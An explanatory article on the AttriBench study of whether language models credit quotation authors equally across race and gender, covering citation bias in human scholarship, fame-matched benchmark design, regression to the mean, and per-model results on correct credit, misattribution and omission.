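# Race and gender disparities in whose authorship language models acknowledge

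## What it means for a language model to credit an author

Large language models are computer programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that answer questions and write prose. People ask them who wrote a poem or said a famous line. In many other answers, an author is relevant but nobody has asked for a name, and the model may or may not give one. Researchers have begun to test whether models credit authors of different races and genders equally.

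In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) introduce AttriBench, a test set of quotations balanced by fame, race and gender. Their introductory example pairs a quotation by the novelist Alice Walker with one by an author about as famous, judging by Google search results. When the researchers asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 who wrote each line, it named both authors correctly. When they asked only for a short summary of the context, its answer about Walker's line named no author. One answer proves little, because the researchers ran the models with some randomness and a second run might have named her. But the example illustrates the difference between being able to name an author and actually doing so.

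### Three outcomes and two sources

Berman and colleagues call a request for the author's name a direct prompt and a request for the context of the quotation an indirect prompt. In this test, an answer to either kind of prompt names one author or none. The answer is correct if it names the true author, a misattribution if it names someone else, and an omission if it names no one.

Misattribution credits the wrong person but gives the reader a claim to check, while omission gives the reader nothing to check. Someone who has never heard of Walker can read a whole paragraph on the setting of her line without learning her name. An accuracy score counts both as misses. However, omission is not always a mistake, since a person who asks about context may have no interest in the author. Berman and colleagues say they treat neither naming nor omitting the author as the correct choice. They look for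 differences between groups in how often the name is omitted.

When a language model names an author, the name can come from what the model learned in training or from its prompt. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word of its training text. If a line often appears beside its author's name in that text, the trained model will tend to produce the name when the line comes up. If the pairing is rare, the model may name a plausible author or decline to answer. Many search assistants also use retrieval, which means they look up documents and add them to the prompt alongside the user's question, so that the model need not rely on its training.

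When a model answers without supplied text and names nobody, it may not know the name, or it may be able to produce the name but leave it out. A direct prompt can help distinguish the two: it drew out Walker's name, so ignorance cannot explain why the other answer omitted her. Another test is to put the author's name in the prompt next to the quotation and ask the indirect question again. Any gap between groups that remains cannot come from names the model never learned, though how much else it learned about each author might still affect the answer.

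### Why fame gets in the way

Well-known authors have an advantage in trained memory that does not come directly from race or gender. Their names appear more often in the training text, beside more copies of their lines. Berman and colleagues sorted authors by the number of Google results for their names and found that, across models, accuracy on direct prompts rose with fame. Search results only approximate how often a name appears in the training data, so the researchers compared them with exact counts of each name in Dolma, a large open collection of text built for training language models. On a logarithmic scale, the two measures correlated at 0.85 in the part of the benchmark that crosses race with gender and at 0.77 in the part that compares four racial groups.

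Fame differs by race and gender, independently of any language model. The collection from which Berman and colleagues drew their quotations was 82% White and 64% male by author. In their sample, before balancing, the base-ten logarithm of search results averaged 5.26 for White men, 5.03 for Black men, 5.02 for White women and 4.77 for Black women. The gap of about half a point between White men and Black women means roughly three times as many results for White men.

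A raw gap between groups proves little about how a model treats them. For example, a hypothetical model might be given 200 quotations, half by men and half by women, and correctly name half of the well-known authors and a tenth of the little-known ones, regardless of gender. If more of the men were well known, the model would be expected to name more men than women.

| | Quotations by men | Correctly credited | Quotations by women | Correctly credited |
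|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known authors | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Little-known authors | 40 | 4 | 80 | 8 |
| All authors | 100 | 34 | 100 | 18 |

The model credits 34% of the quotations by men and 18% of those by women, although it credits men and women at the same rate at each level of fame. The 16-point gap arises entirely because more of the men are well known. Fame matching, which means choosing authors from each group so that their measured prominence is about equal, would remove the gap.

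However, authors become well known partly because other people credit them, and the people who wrote the training text did not credit authors evenly. A fair test should therefore not simply adjust for fame as if it were neutral.

### The human record

In 1968, the sociologist Robert K. Merton named one form of this unevenness the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they had. As he restated it twenty years later in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, scientists of great repute receive a lot of recognition for particular contributions, while their peers withhold it from scientists who have not yet made their mark. Much of the evidence came from interviews with Nobel laureates, who are fairly credible sources here because they were describing a bias in their own favour.

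Joint work allows a cleaner comparison. The geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published two papers back to back, swapped the order of their names between them, and regarded the pair as a single piece of work. Lewontin was better known to the readers, and the paper that listed him first drew about 525 citations, compared with 310 for the other. One paper set out a method and the other applied it, so content may account for part of the difference. Harriet Zuckerman did the interviews for Merton's own 1968 article, and he later conceded in a footnote that it should have appeared under both their names.

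In *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science* (1993), the historian Margaret Rossiter named the systematic under-recognition of women in science the Matilda effect. The name comes from Matilda Joslyn Gage, a nineteenth-century American suffragist who described the pattern and then fell into obscurity herself. Nettie Stevens and E. B. Wilson both discovered in 1905 that chromosomes determine sex, but the textbooks credit Wilson. Otto Hahn alone received the Nobel Prize for nuclear fission, although Lise Meitner had worked with him for decades and had recognised what their results meant. Reference books show the same pattern. The *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, published between 1970 and 1980, had about 2,000 entries, of which 25 were for women. Rossiter selected her cases to make a point, and she admits that nobody has a scale for how famous a scientist ought to be. Her cases establish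 that under-recognition happens, but counts across many citations give a better idea of its extent.

In *Intersectional inequalities in science*, Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022) analysed 5.4 million articles and 1.6 million US-based first authors from 2008 to 2019. They inferred gender from given names and race from surnames, using census figures on how many people with each surname report each race. An author whose surname is 70% Black and 30% White in the census counts as 0.7 of a Black author and 0.3 of a White author. Many Black and White Americans share surnames, so the method probably blurs differences between those two groups.

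Men received more citations than women. Part of the gap reflects the fields people work in, since some fields cite more heavily than others. When the researchers adjusted each article's citations for its field and year, the gap narrowed for White, Black and Latina women but did not close. Differences in narrower topics did not fully explain it either. In the social sciences, Black, White and Latina women had fewer citations than every other group, and in health research men of all races were cited more than women across the range of topics. The pattern by race was less consistent. Asian authors were the most cited overall, but in the most heavily cited social science topics White and Black men were cited as much as Asian men.

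The gender result is typical of the field. *Gender gap in citations, h-index, and representation* reports that most studies find fewer citations for women, across methods, disciplines and countries. Proposed reasons include research output, networks and choice of topic, so the gap does not directly measure prejudice. Women can also lose credit earlier, when authorship is decided. According to the literature review in *Attribution of credit in acknowledgements*, they are less likely to be named as authors because others undervalue their contributions.

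AttriBench uses quotations, which people also misattribute. *Anonymous was a woman*, a Yale Alumni Magazine article by Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, collects well-known lines by women, many of which people now credit to more famous men. Perhaps the best-known is the promise to defend to the death someone's right to say a thing one disapproves of. Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote it in a book published in 1906 to summarize Voltaire's attitude, but Bartlett's, the standard American collection, lists it under Voltaire. The article traces a popular definition of success, usually credited to Ralph Waldo Emerson or Robert Louis Stevenson, to Bessie Stanley of Kansas, who won a magazine contest with it in 1905. It also credits Marianne Williamson with a passage about "our deepest fear" that many people place in a speech by Nelson Mandela. Because Shapiro looked for women's lines, the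 list cannot show how often obscure men lose credit in the same way.

Cases like Hall's cause problems for both language models and the people who test them. If Hall's sentence appears with Voltaire's name in most of the training text, a model that predicts the text well will name the wrong author. A model that correctly names Hall will be marked wrong if the test's answer key repeats the popular error.

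*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) infers from the citation studies that models trained on such text could automate and amplify its inequities. This is plausible, but it needs testing model by model and task by task. The paper notes earlier research in which biases by gender, ethnicity and country were weaker in models' suggested references than in human citation, or even slightly corrected. The human record also contains no single ranking of groups for a model to copy. For example, Asian authors lead in citations within American science, but we can infer very little from that about who gets named as the source of an aphorism.

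### Race and gender together

Kozlowski and colleagues crossed race with gender because separate averages can mislead, an argument that comes from legal scholarship. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, criticised a "single-axis framework" in which courts, feminist theory and antiracist politics treat race and sex separately. Her opening example is *DeGraffenreid v General Motors* (1976). General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. During a recession it laid people off by seniority, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. Five Black women sued. The court found no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate, because the company had hired women before 1964, though those women were white. It dismissed the race claim, recommended that the plaintiffs join another suit on race alone, and refused to let them combine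 the two grounds. The hiring of white women made the company's record on women look acceptable, and the court did not examine its record on Black women separately.

Crenshaw went further, arguing that the intersectional experience "is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". In numerical terms, this means that the gap for Black women exceeds the race gap and the gender gap added together, which data could support or contradict. Studies need to examine Black women separately in either case, because even if the two disadvantages merely add, people who face both will do worse than the average for women or the average for Black people suggests.

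Disparities are harder to establish in smaller groups, a problem Crenshaw also describes. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, the court would not let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees. That left her with statistics on Black women alone, and there were too few of them to establish a significant disparity. Researchers who divide authors into smaller groups face the same difficulty.

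Computer scientists took up the idea with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Existing collections of test faces were mostly lighter-skinned (79.6% in one and 86.2% in another), so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They reported errors separately for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

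An average can hide such a result. If darker-skinned women make up one face in twenty, an error rate of 34.7% for them adds less than two percentage points to the overall error rate. A single rate for all women would also obscure the result, because lighter-skinned women had a lower error rate. The programs in that audit are out of date, and guessing gender from a face has little in common with naming the author of a sentence. But researchers kept the practice of reporting results by intersectional subgroup, a group defined by two or more attributes together.

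### Three standards of fairness

Whether a gap counts as unfair depends on what the researcher holds equal. One standard requires equal rates of correct credit for comparable authors. The invented model in the table meets it, because women and men who are equally well known have the same chance of being credited correctly. Fame matching relies on this standard, which is a good way to test whether a model adds a disparity of its own. But it misses recognition already lost to the Matilda effect. If Hall is obscure partly because Voltaire gets the credit for her best line, comparing her with an equally obscure man leaves that loss out of the measurement.

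Another standard compares the people a model names with a reference distribution, meaning the shares that each group ought to have in the output. The invented model credits 52 quotations correctly, 18 of them by women, or 35%. Women wrote half of the quotations, so against that reference the model falls short. Among the quotations by well-known authors, however, women wrote only 20 of 80, and against that 25% the same output favours women. He turns this kind of comparison into a ratio:

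selection rate ratio = group's share of the selected items ÷ group's share of the available items

A ratio of 1 means that a group appears as often as its share of the pool predicts. For women in the table, the ratio is 0.69 when the pool is all quotations and 1.38 when it is only quotations from well-known authors.

The choice of reference matters just as much in real cases. Kozlowski and colleagues put women at 28.4% of the American scientific workforce, but at 72.8% in psychology and 14.5% in engineering. A list of engineers with three women among ten names overstates women's share of the profession and understates their share of the population. Which share the list should match can't be settled by calculation, because it depends on whether the user wants a picture of the field as it is or a list that works against its imbalance.

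The remaining standard is that nothing should change when only the author's name changes. He applied it by giving models real titles and abstracts under invented author names, male in one version and female in another, and asking which papers to cite. The table cannot illustrate this standard because its model works from memory, and swapping the name on a remembered quotation would change the right answer. Suppose instead that the same model summarises 100 unfamiliar passages with authors' names attached, and mentions the author in 60 summaries when the names are men's but in 50 when the same passages carry women's names. It fails this standard, even though it credits equally famous men and women at equal rates.

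A name swap gives stronger evidence of cause than the other comparisons because only the name changes while the text stays the same. But it also removes the real author and everything the model has learned about her. For example, a model could treat invented men and women identically and still omit Alice Walker's name from an answer about her words.

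## A quotation benchmark that balances fame, race and gender

Swapping names cannot test how well models identify real authors, so Berman and colleagues chose authors for AttriBench in a way that made the groups comparable. They narrowed half a million quotations to two sets of fewer than 8,000 each. One set compares groups defined by both race and gender, and the other compares four racial groups. How much can be learned about a model from a gap between groups depends on how well each selection step worked.

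### The source and the filters

The quotations come from JSTET, a corpus that Goel, Madhok and Garg used in a 2018 paper on suggesting quotations to go with images. A public copy, *quotes 500k*, pairs each quotation with a name, often a book title, and a few tags. Its opening entries are nearly all about love, with names ranging from Jane Austen and Shakespeare to Nicholas Sparks, Lady Gaga and the Bible. Some tags mark doubtful credits, such as "attributed-no-source" on a line about making a woman laugh credited to Marilyn Monroe, and "widely-misattributed" on a line about love and courage credited to Lao Tzu. The corpus therefore records whom people usually credit, who may not have written the line.

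Berman and colleagues first removed entries credited to organisations or to several people, which they found by searching the author field for terms such as "&", "feat.", "Orchestra" and "University". They stored both names for any author with an alias. They standardised spacing and initials, so that "C.S. Lewis" and "CS Lewis" became one author, and deleted bylines from the ends of quotations, because the name would have given away the answer. They kept only quotations of 5 to 30 words in Latin script, with at most ten per author.

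When two entries overlapped, the researchers kept the longer text. When the same quotation appeared under different authors, they dropped it, which removed some of the most disputed lines. The second rule would remove Hall's line about free speech if the corpus listed it under both Hall and Voltaire, but not if it credited only Voltaire. Such misattributions are probably too rare to change the group averages much. The researchers checked the attributions of 200 quotations by hand, 100 from each finished set, and found two mistakes. However, this check could miss popular errors that some reference works repeat.

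### How authors got their race and gender labels

The researchers first searched Wikidata, a free database of structured facts, for each author's name. They retrieved up to three entries and checked them for gender and race or ethnicity. They looked past the top entry because some entries are nearly empty. This could pick up a different person with the same name, but they report that the later entries belonged to the right person.

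If Wikidata lacked this information, the researchers put multiple-choice questions to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's sonar, which can search the web. The questions gave only the author's name. The race options, shuffled for each request, were Black, White, Asian, Middle Eastern, Indigenous, Latino and Other. The gender options were male, female and other. The researchers kept an author only if both models gave the same answer, and excluded anyone whom either model placed in "Other". They then dropped the Middle Eastern and Indigenous groups because these were too small.

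Wikidata often records an author's gender but rarely their race. In the set that crosses race with gender, Wikidata supplied between 70% and 80% of the gender labels in each group. The models supplied most of the race labels in every group, and nearly all in some.

| Set | Group | Race label from Wikidata | Race label from the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | Black women | 27.9% | 72.1% |
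| Race and gender | Black men | 18.2% | 81.8% |
| Race and gender | White women | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| Race and gender | White men | 5.4% | 94.6% |
| Four racial groups | Black | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| Four racial groups | White | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| Four racial groups | Asian | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| Four racial groups | Latino | 2.8% | 97.2% |

To check the labels, the researchers examined 25 authors from each of the eight groups by hand and found two labeled with the wrong race or gender, an error rate of 1%. This suggests the labels are accurate overall, since two errors in 200 would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 4%. The evidence is weaker for any single group, because even a group with no errors among its 25 authors could have a true error rate of around 10%.

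The authors who were dropped may matter more than the few with wrong labels. Two models are most likely to give different labels to people of mixed heritage and people they have little information about. For example, a model with no information about a Black American novelist called Johnson has little to go on, because many White Americans share the surname. It may label the novelist White, or the two models may disagree and the novelist would be dropped. An equally obscure author with a distinctively Japanese or Spanish surname would be easier to label and more likely to stay. If this happened often, the Black authors in AttriBench would be unusually familiar to language models, and the benchmark would understate the gap between Black and White authors. This is conjecture, but bias from model-made labels need not favour the paper's conclusion.

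The categories also leave people out. The benchmark has no authors outside the two genders, and because the race question accepts only one answer, an author who is both Black and Latino has to be labeled as one or the other. The skew of the source is also an estimate, since the White labels behind the 82% figure came from GPT-4o-mini alone. In the finished benchmark, both models had to agree on every label made by a model.

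### Matching authors four at a time

AttriBench measures an author's fame as the base-ten logarithm of their number of Google results, so 100,000 results gives a score of 5 and a million gives a score of 6. The researchers excluded authors with fewer than 1,000 results, a score below 3.

They then built groups of four authors. In the set that crosses race with gender, each group has one Black woman, one Black man, one White woman and one White man. Black women were the scarcest category, so the procedure shuffles their list, takes each woman in turn as the reference author, and looks for partners in the other three categories. In the set of four racial categories, the reference authors are Latino.

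The procedure is greedy, meaning that it never revises an earlier match. If the White men it picks are usually a little more famous than their reference authors, the small differences add up to a more famous group. To prevent this, the procedure keeps a running total of the differences for each comparison group, called the offset. It subtracts the offset from the reference author's fame to get a target, then scans upward from the target until it finds an available author with a similar number of quotations.

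Suppose the next reference author is a Black woman with 100,000 results, a fame of 5.00. So far, the White men's total fame is 0.20 too high, the Black men's is 0.10 too low, and the White women's is on target. The match might then go as follows, with invented figures.

| | White man | White woman | Black man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset before the match | +0.20 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Target fame | 4.80 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
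| Fame of the author found | 4.85 | 5.10 | 5.40 |
| Difference from the reference author | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Difference squared | 0.0225 | 0.0100 | 0.1600 |
| Offset after the match | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.30 |

The procedure accepts a match if the squared differences add up to less than the number of comparison groups, which is three:

E = (h₁ − h)² + (h₂ − h)² + (h₃ − h)² < 3

Here h is the reference author's fame and h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the fame scores of the three partners. In the example, E is 0.0225 + 0.0100 + 0.1600 = 0.1925, so the match stands, even though the Black man has two and a half times as many results as the Black woman. His group's offset is now +0.30, so the next search for a Black man will start 0.30 lower.

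The procedure similarly matches authors on their number of quotations. It sorts them into bins of 1, 2–3, 4–7 and 8–10 quotations and looks for partners in the reference author's bin, moving to lower bins if it finds no match. If the four authors in the example have 5, 6, 4 and 7 quotations, each contributes four, the smallest count. This prevents any group from gaining an advantage by having more quotations from its best-known authors.

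The result depends on how the list is shuffled, so Berman and colleagues ran the procedure 100 times. They ranked the runs on five criteria: more authors, more quotations, higher average fame, a smaller difference in average fame between groups, and closer individual matches. The run with the lowest sum of ranks became the benchmark. None of the criteria involves a tested model's answers, so no run could be chosen because it showed large gaps.

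| | Race and gender | Four racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 2,968 (742 per group) | 3,324 (831 per group) |
| Quotations | 7,964 (1,991 per group) | 7,656 (1,914 per group) |
| Average fame | 5.03 | 5.10 |
| Largest difference in average fame | 0.0017 | 0.0006 |
| Root-mean-square error of matches | 0.2985 | 0.3143 |

After matching, the groups' averages differ by only 0.0017 on the logarithmic scale, or about 0.4% in search results. Before matching, the gap between White men and Black women was threefold.

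Individual matches are much looser. The root-mean-square error is roughly the typical difference between a reference author and a partner, and 0.30 on this scale means a factor of two. If the differences follow a bell curve, about a third of partners differ from their reference author by more than a factor of two, and about one in twenty by more than a factor of four. The acceptance rule would even allow a partner with fifty times as many results as the reference author, if the other two partners matched exactly.

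This looseness matters less when comparing group averages, because differences in opposite directions largely cancel out across hundreds of authors. It would still matter if one group had a much wider spread of fame than another. If models rarely credit anyone below a certain level of fame and usually credit those well above it, a group split between very famous and obscure authors could score differently from a group of moderately famous authors with the same average fame. The researchers plotted the distribution of fame in each group, and the curves broadly align.

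### Equal measured fame and equal real fame

Search results are a noisy measure of how often an author's name appears in a model's training data. Berman and colleagues note that the counts depend on how Google indexes pages, that a little-known author may share a name with a celebrity, and that some of what Google finds is missing from training data. This noise causes regression to the mean. Low measured scores in a group with a high average are on average too low, and high measured scores in a group with a low average are on average too high.

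Matching lowered White men's average measured fame from 5.26 to 5.03 and raised Black women's from 4.77 to 5.03. It did so by favouring White men who measured low for their group and Black women who measured high for theirs. Some of these White men really are less well known, but others measured low by chance and are better known than their scores indicate. Some of the Black women measured high by chance, perhaps because they share a name with somebody famous. Two groups with equal measured fame can therefore differ in real fame.

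In *Controlling Nuisance Variables by Using a Matched-Groups Design*, Breaugh and Arnold used simulations to examine this effect, which they call regression toward different means. They argue that researchers pay too little attention to it. A larger sample does not fix the problem, because with more data even a small leftover difference becomes statistically significant. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) examined statistical adjustment, which is closely related to matching, and found that controlling for an unreliable measure often produces spurious effects. In some of their simulations the rate of false findings approached 100%, and it was highest when samples were large and reliability was moderate.

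A rough calculation, which Berman and colleagues do not make, gives the likely size of the problem in AttriBench. It needs the reliability of the fame measure, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences and not noise. If two measures of the same thing are equally noisy and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between them equals their reliability. For the set that crosses race with gender, the correlation of 0.85 between search results and Dolma name counts is therefore a reasonable starting value. The best estimate of an author's real fame then lies between the measured score and the group's average:

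estimated real fame = group average + reliability × (measured fame − group average)

| Group | Average before matching | Measured average after matching | Estimated real average after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 5.26 | 5.03 | 5.06 |
| Black men | 5.03 | 5.03 | 5.03 |
| White women | 5.02 | 5.03 | 5.03 |
| Black women | 4.77 | 5.03 | 4.99 |

The estimated gap between White men and Black women is 0.15 × 0.49, or about 0.07, so White men's names would appear about 18% more often. Their advantage over Black men and White women would be about 8%. Among the four racial groups, the correlation with Dolma was lower, at 0.77, and White authors started half a point above Asian authors, so by the same calculation they would get about 30% more exposure.

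These figures could be too high or too low. Google results and Dolma counts both count names rather than people, so sharing a name with someone famous inflates an author's figures on both. These shared errors would raise the correlation above the true reliability, so the remaining gap would be larger than estimated. Berman and colleagues think such shared names are fairly rare, because all their authors are notable public figures. But if Dolma counts are noisier than search results, the reliability of search results is above 0.85 and the gap is smaller than estimated. The averages before matching also come from a sample of the source and may include authors below the 1,000-result minimum.

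The estimated pattern is a problem for the benchmark because, like the models' accuracy, it is highest for White men and lowest for Black women. Regression to the mean could therefore account for part of the accuracy gap, but probably only a small part, because the estimated differences are too small. The strongest models' accuracy on direct prompts is about ten percentage points higher for White men than for the other groups. If 18% more exposure raised accuracy by ten points, a tenfold increase at the same rate would raise it by about 137 points, which is impossible. Even if reliability were only 0.5, a tenfold increase would have to raise accuracy by about 41 points, which is a lot for models that name only about a quarter of the authors correctly.

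A better measure of fame would further reduce the bias left after adjustment. Earlier work had suggested that this bias does not always shrink as the measure improves, but *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* reworks the derivation and concludes that this result was an artefact.

### The checks on the fame measure

Within the four race-gender groups, the correlation between search results and name counts in Dolma ranged from 0.84 to 0.87. Within the four racial groups it ranged from 0.69 to 0.85, so search results are a noticeably poorer guide to Dolma counts for some racial groups than for others. When Berman and colleagues divided authors into ten bands by each measure, most fell in the same or a nearby band on both.

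A correlation between search results and Dolma counts shows that the two measures rank authors similarly, but not that the groups are equally famous by Dolma count. If every White man's name appeared in Dolma twice as often as his search results would predict, the correlation among White men would be the same. Comparing the groups' average Dolma counts would test the balance more directly.

The researchers' other check does compare averages, and it is the best available answer to the objection about regression to the mean. For 3,188 quotations, 797 from each race-gender group, they searched Google for the author's name together with the exact text of the quotation. This is closer to the task itself, which requires linking a name to a particular line. They added one to each result count and took the base-ten logarithm. Black women averaged 1.670, White men 1.659, Black men 1.656 and White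 women 1.569, which correspond to typical counts of about 46, 45, 44 and 36 results.

White men trail Black women by 0.01 on this measure, whereas an 18% advantage would put them about 0.07 ahead. The higher accuracy for White men than for Black women is therefore hard to explain by how often their names appear beside their quotations. White women's names appear with their quotations about a fifth less often than White men's do, which could explain part of the gap between those two groups.

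The check covers fewer than half of the quotations in the set and again relies on Google. It also misses copies of a quotation that circulate with no name or the wrong name, which would make the true author harder to learn.

### Era, genre and language

Matching on fame can also make groups differ more in other ways, which Breaugh and Arnold call systematic unmatching. On average, the White men in AttriBench are less famous than those in the source, and the Black women are more famous. A lesser-known White man and an unusually well-known Black woman may have written in different periods and for different readers. Berman and colleagues did not match authors on era, genre or original language, and they acknowledge that their measure of fame does not capture everything that affects attribution.

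Language is a particular concern in the set of four racial groups. The source includes English translations of Pablo Neruda, Paulo Coelho and Haruki Murakami. A sentence can be translated into English in several ways, and a model may have learned a different wording from the one in the test. Latino and Asian authors are probably more likely than White or Black authors to appear in translation, which could lower models' accuracy on their work for reasons that have little to do with how models treat race. A Chinese name can also have several English spellings, in which case a search for only one understates the author's fame.

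A quotation's genre could affect whether a model names an author at all. One entry in the source, credited to J. K. Rowling, is an exchange between Dumbledore and Snape. A model can explain the context of such a line well by describing the scene and characters without mentioning the novelist. An aphorism has no scene, so its author is a larger part of its context. If one group's quotations include more fictional dialogue, models may omit that group's authors more often even if race and gender have no effect. Gender could similarly skew the comparison of the four racial groups, because the share of women may differ between them.

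Matching on all these features would make the comparison cleaner, but the researchers would quickly run out of authors. Their sample of the source had 6,098 White men but only 847 Black women and 938 Latino authors. They left gender out of the four-group set because balancing it would have made the set much smaller and fame harder to match.

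## Who is named, who is misnamed and who is left out

After matching the authors, Berman and colleagues gave the quotations to 11 language models. Every model credited White men correctly more often than any other group. The models also left out White men's names least often, but that result is harder to interpret because an answer can lack a name for several reasons, and many of the names the models do give are wrong.

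### How the researchers ran the test

The models were GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from Google, Llama-4 Maverick from Meta, Mixtral-8x7B from Mistral, and five Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model received the direct prompt for the author and the indirect prompt for the context, and none searched the web.

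A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely word. The researchers chose 0.7 to resemble ordinary use, and averaged three answers to each prompt. They turned off the step-by-step reasoning that some models do before answering, except in GPT-OSS-120B, where they set it to low, the minimum. Reasoning might help a model recall an author, or make it more likely to mention one, so the results may not hold for models that reason first.

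The researchers also ran both prompts with evidence attached. A separate program turned every quotation in AttriBench into a list of numbers, so that similar quotations had similar numbers. For each question, the researchers added the five closest quotations to the prompt, along with their authors and similarity scores. Because the collection included the quotation being tested, it always appeared among the five, with its true author and a perfect score of 1.0. Real searches, by contrast, can miss the right page or return pages that disagree. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 and Claude only 1,200 quotations in this part.

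A program then searched each answer for the true author's name, including known spellings and aliases, and for anything else that resembled an author's name. The researchers report 99% accuracy on 1,000 random answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. But a summary can name someone without crediting them with the line, for example by explaining that the speaker was replying to a politician, and the program might count some of these people as wrong authors.

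### Correct credit

The models identified few authors even on direct prompts. Claude and GPT-5.1 did best, naming about 27% correctly in the set that crosses race with gender and 22% or 23% in the set of four racial groups. Six of the 11 models named fewer than 10% correctly. In the table, the four columns for men and women come from the race-and-gender set, and the other four from the set of racial groups. All figures are the percentage of answers that named the true author when the models were given the direct prompt without evidence.

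| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | White | Black | Asian | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.0 | 25.0 | 22.9 | 24.8 | 32.0 | 23.4 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.7 | 25.6 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 29.4 | 21.1 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 26.5 | 19.6 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 18.4 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
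| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.0 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 15.6 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.3 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 11.7 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.8 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
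| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

White men lead by nine percentage points with GPT-5.1 and by ten with Claude. The lead is smaller in points for weaker models but often larger in proportion. GPT-5.1 names White men about 1.4 times as often as Black women, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite names White men about twice as often.

Black women do not consistently have the lowest accuracy in Berman and colleagues' figures, although the paper says they do. They come last with four models and tie for last with Mixtral, while Black men and White women each come last with three. Averaged over all 11 models, accuracy is 17.3% for White men, 11.3% for White women, and 10.9% for both Black men and Black women. The leftover differences in fame estimated earlier don't fit this pattern well, because they would put Black women clearly below the two groups in the middle.

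The paper also overstates one result about race. It reports that nine of the 11 models named White authors at least twice as often as both Latino and Asian authors. That holds for Latino authors, but only Claude, DeepSeek and Mixtral show at least a twofold gap for both groups. The gaps are still large. GPT-5.1, for example, named 32% of White authors and 17% of Asian authors. Translated quotations may account for part of these gaps.

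Newer models may do better. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites AttriBench and tests six leading models for mistakes about an author's age, but it does not repeat the quotation test.

### Answers that name nobody

The models credited fewer authors correctly on indirect prompts. In the race-and-gender set, GPT-5.1 fell from 26.7% to 13.0% and Kimi-K2.5 from 22.5% to 16.4%. GPT-5.1 had the higher score on direct prompts, but it was less likely than Kimi-K2.5 to credit authors correctly in a summary.

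Berman and colleagues use the word suppression for a failure to credit the author on an indirect prompt. Omission suppression, or S_omit, is the share of answers to the indirect prompt, without evidence, that name nobody:

S_omit = P(M(q) = ∅ | indirect prompt, no evidence)

Here q is a quotation, M(q) is the set of authors named in the answer, and ∅ means that the set is empty.

| S_omit (%) | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
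|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.4 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 25.8 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 40.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1 | 78.7 | 76.6 | 81.5 |

All 11 models omitted names least often for White men and most often for Black women. S_omit averaged 47% for White men, 57% for White women, 58% for Black men and 61% for Black women. In the other set, it averaged 48% for White authors, 56% for Black authors, 58% for Latino authors and 61% for Asian authors.

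These figures include authors whom the models could not have named, so they do not measure how often models withhold names they know. S_omit also does not count a wrong name as an omission, so a model can lower its score by guessing.

Across the four groups, GPT-5.1 named nobody in about 58% of its answers to the indirect prompt and the true author in 13%. In the remaining 29% it gave a wrong name, more than twice as often as it gave the right one. The share of wrong names can be calculated the same way for each group.

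| GPT-5.1, indirect prompt | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No name | 47.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| True author | 18.3% | 11.2% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Wrong name | 34.6% | 28.5% | 28.9% | 24.7% |

GPT-5.1 left out the author's name 16.8 percentage points less often for lines by White men than for lines by Black women. It gave the correct name 6.9 points more often for the White men's lines and a wrong name 9.9 points more often. More than half of the gap therefore did not benefit the White men who wrote the lines, because the model credited someone else.

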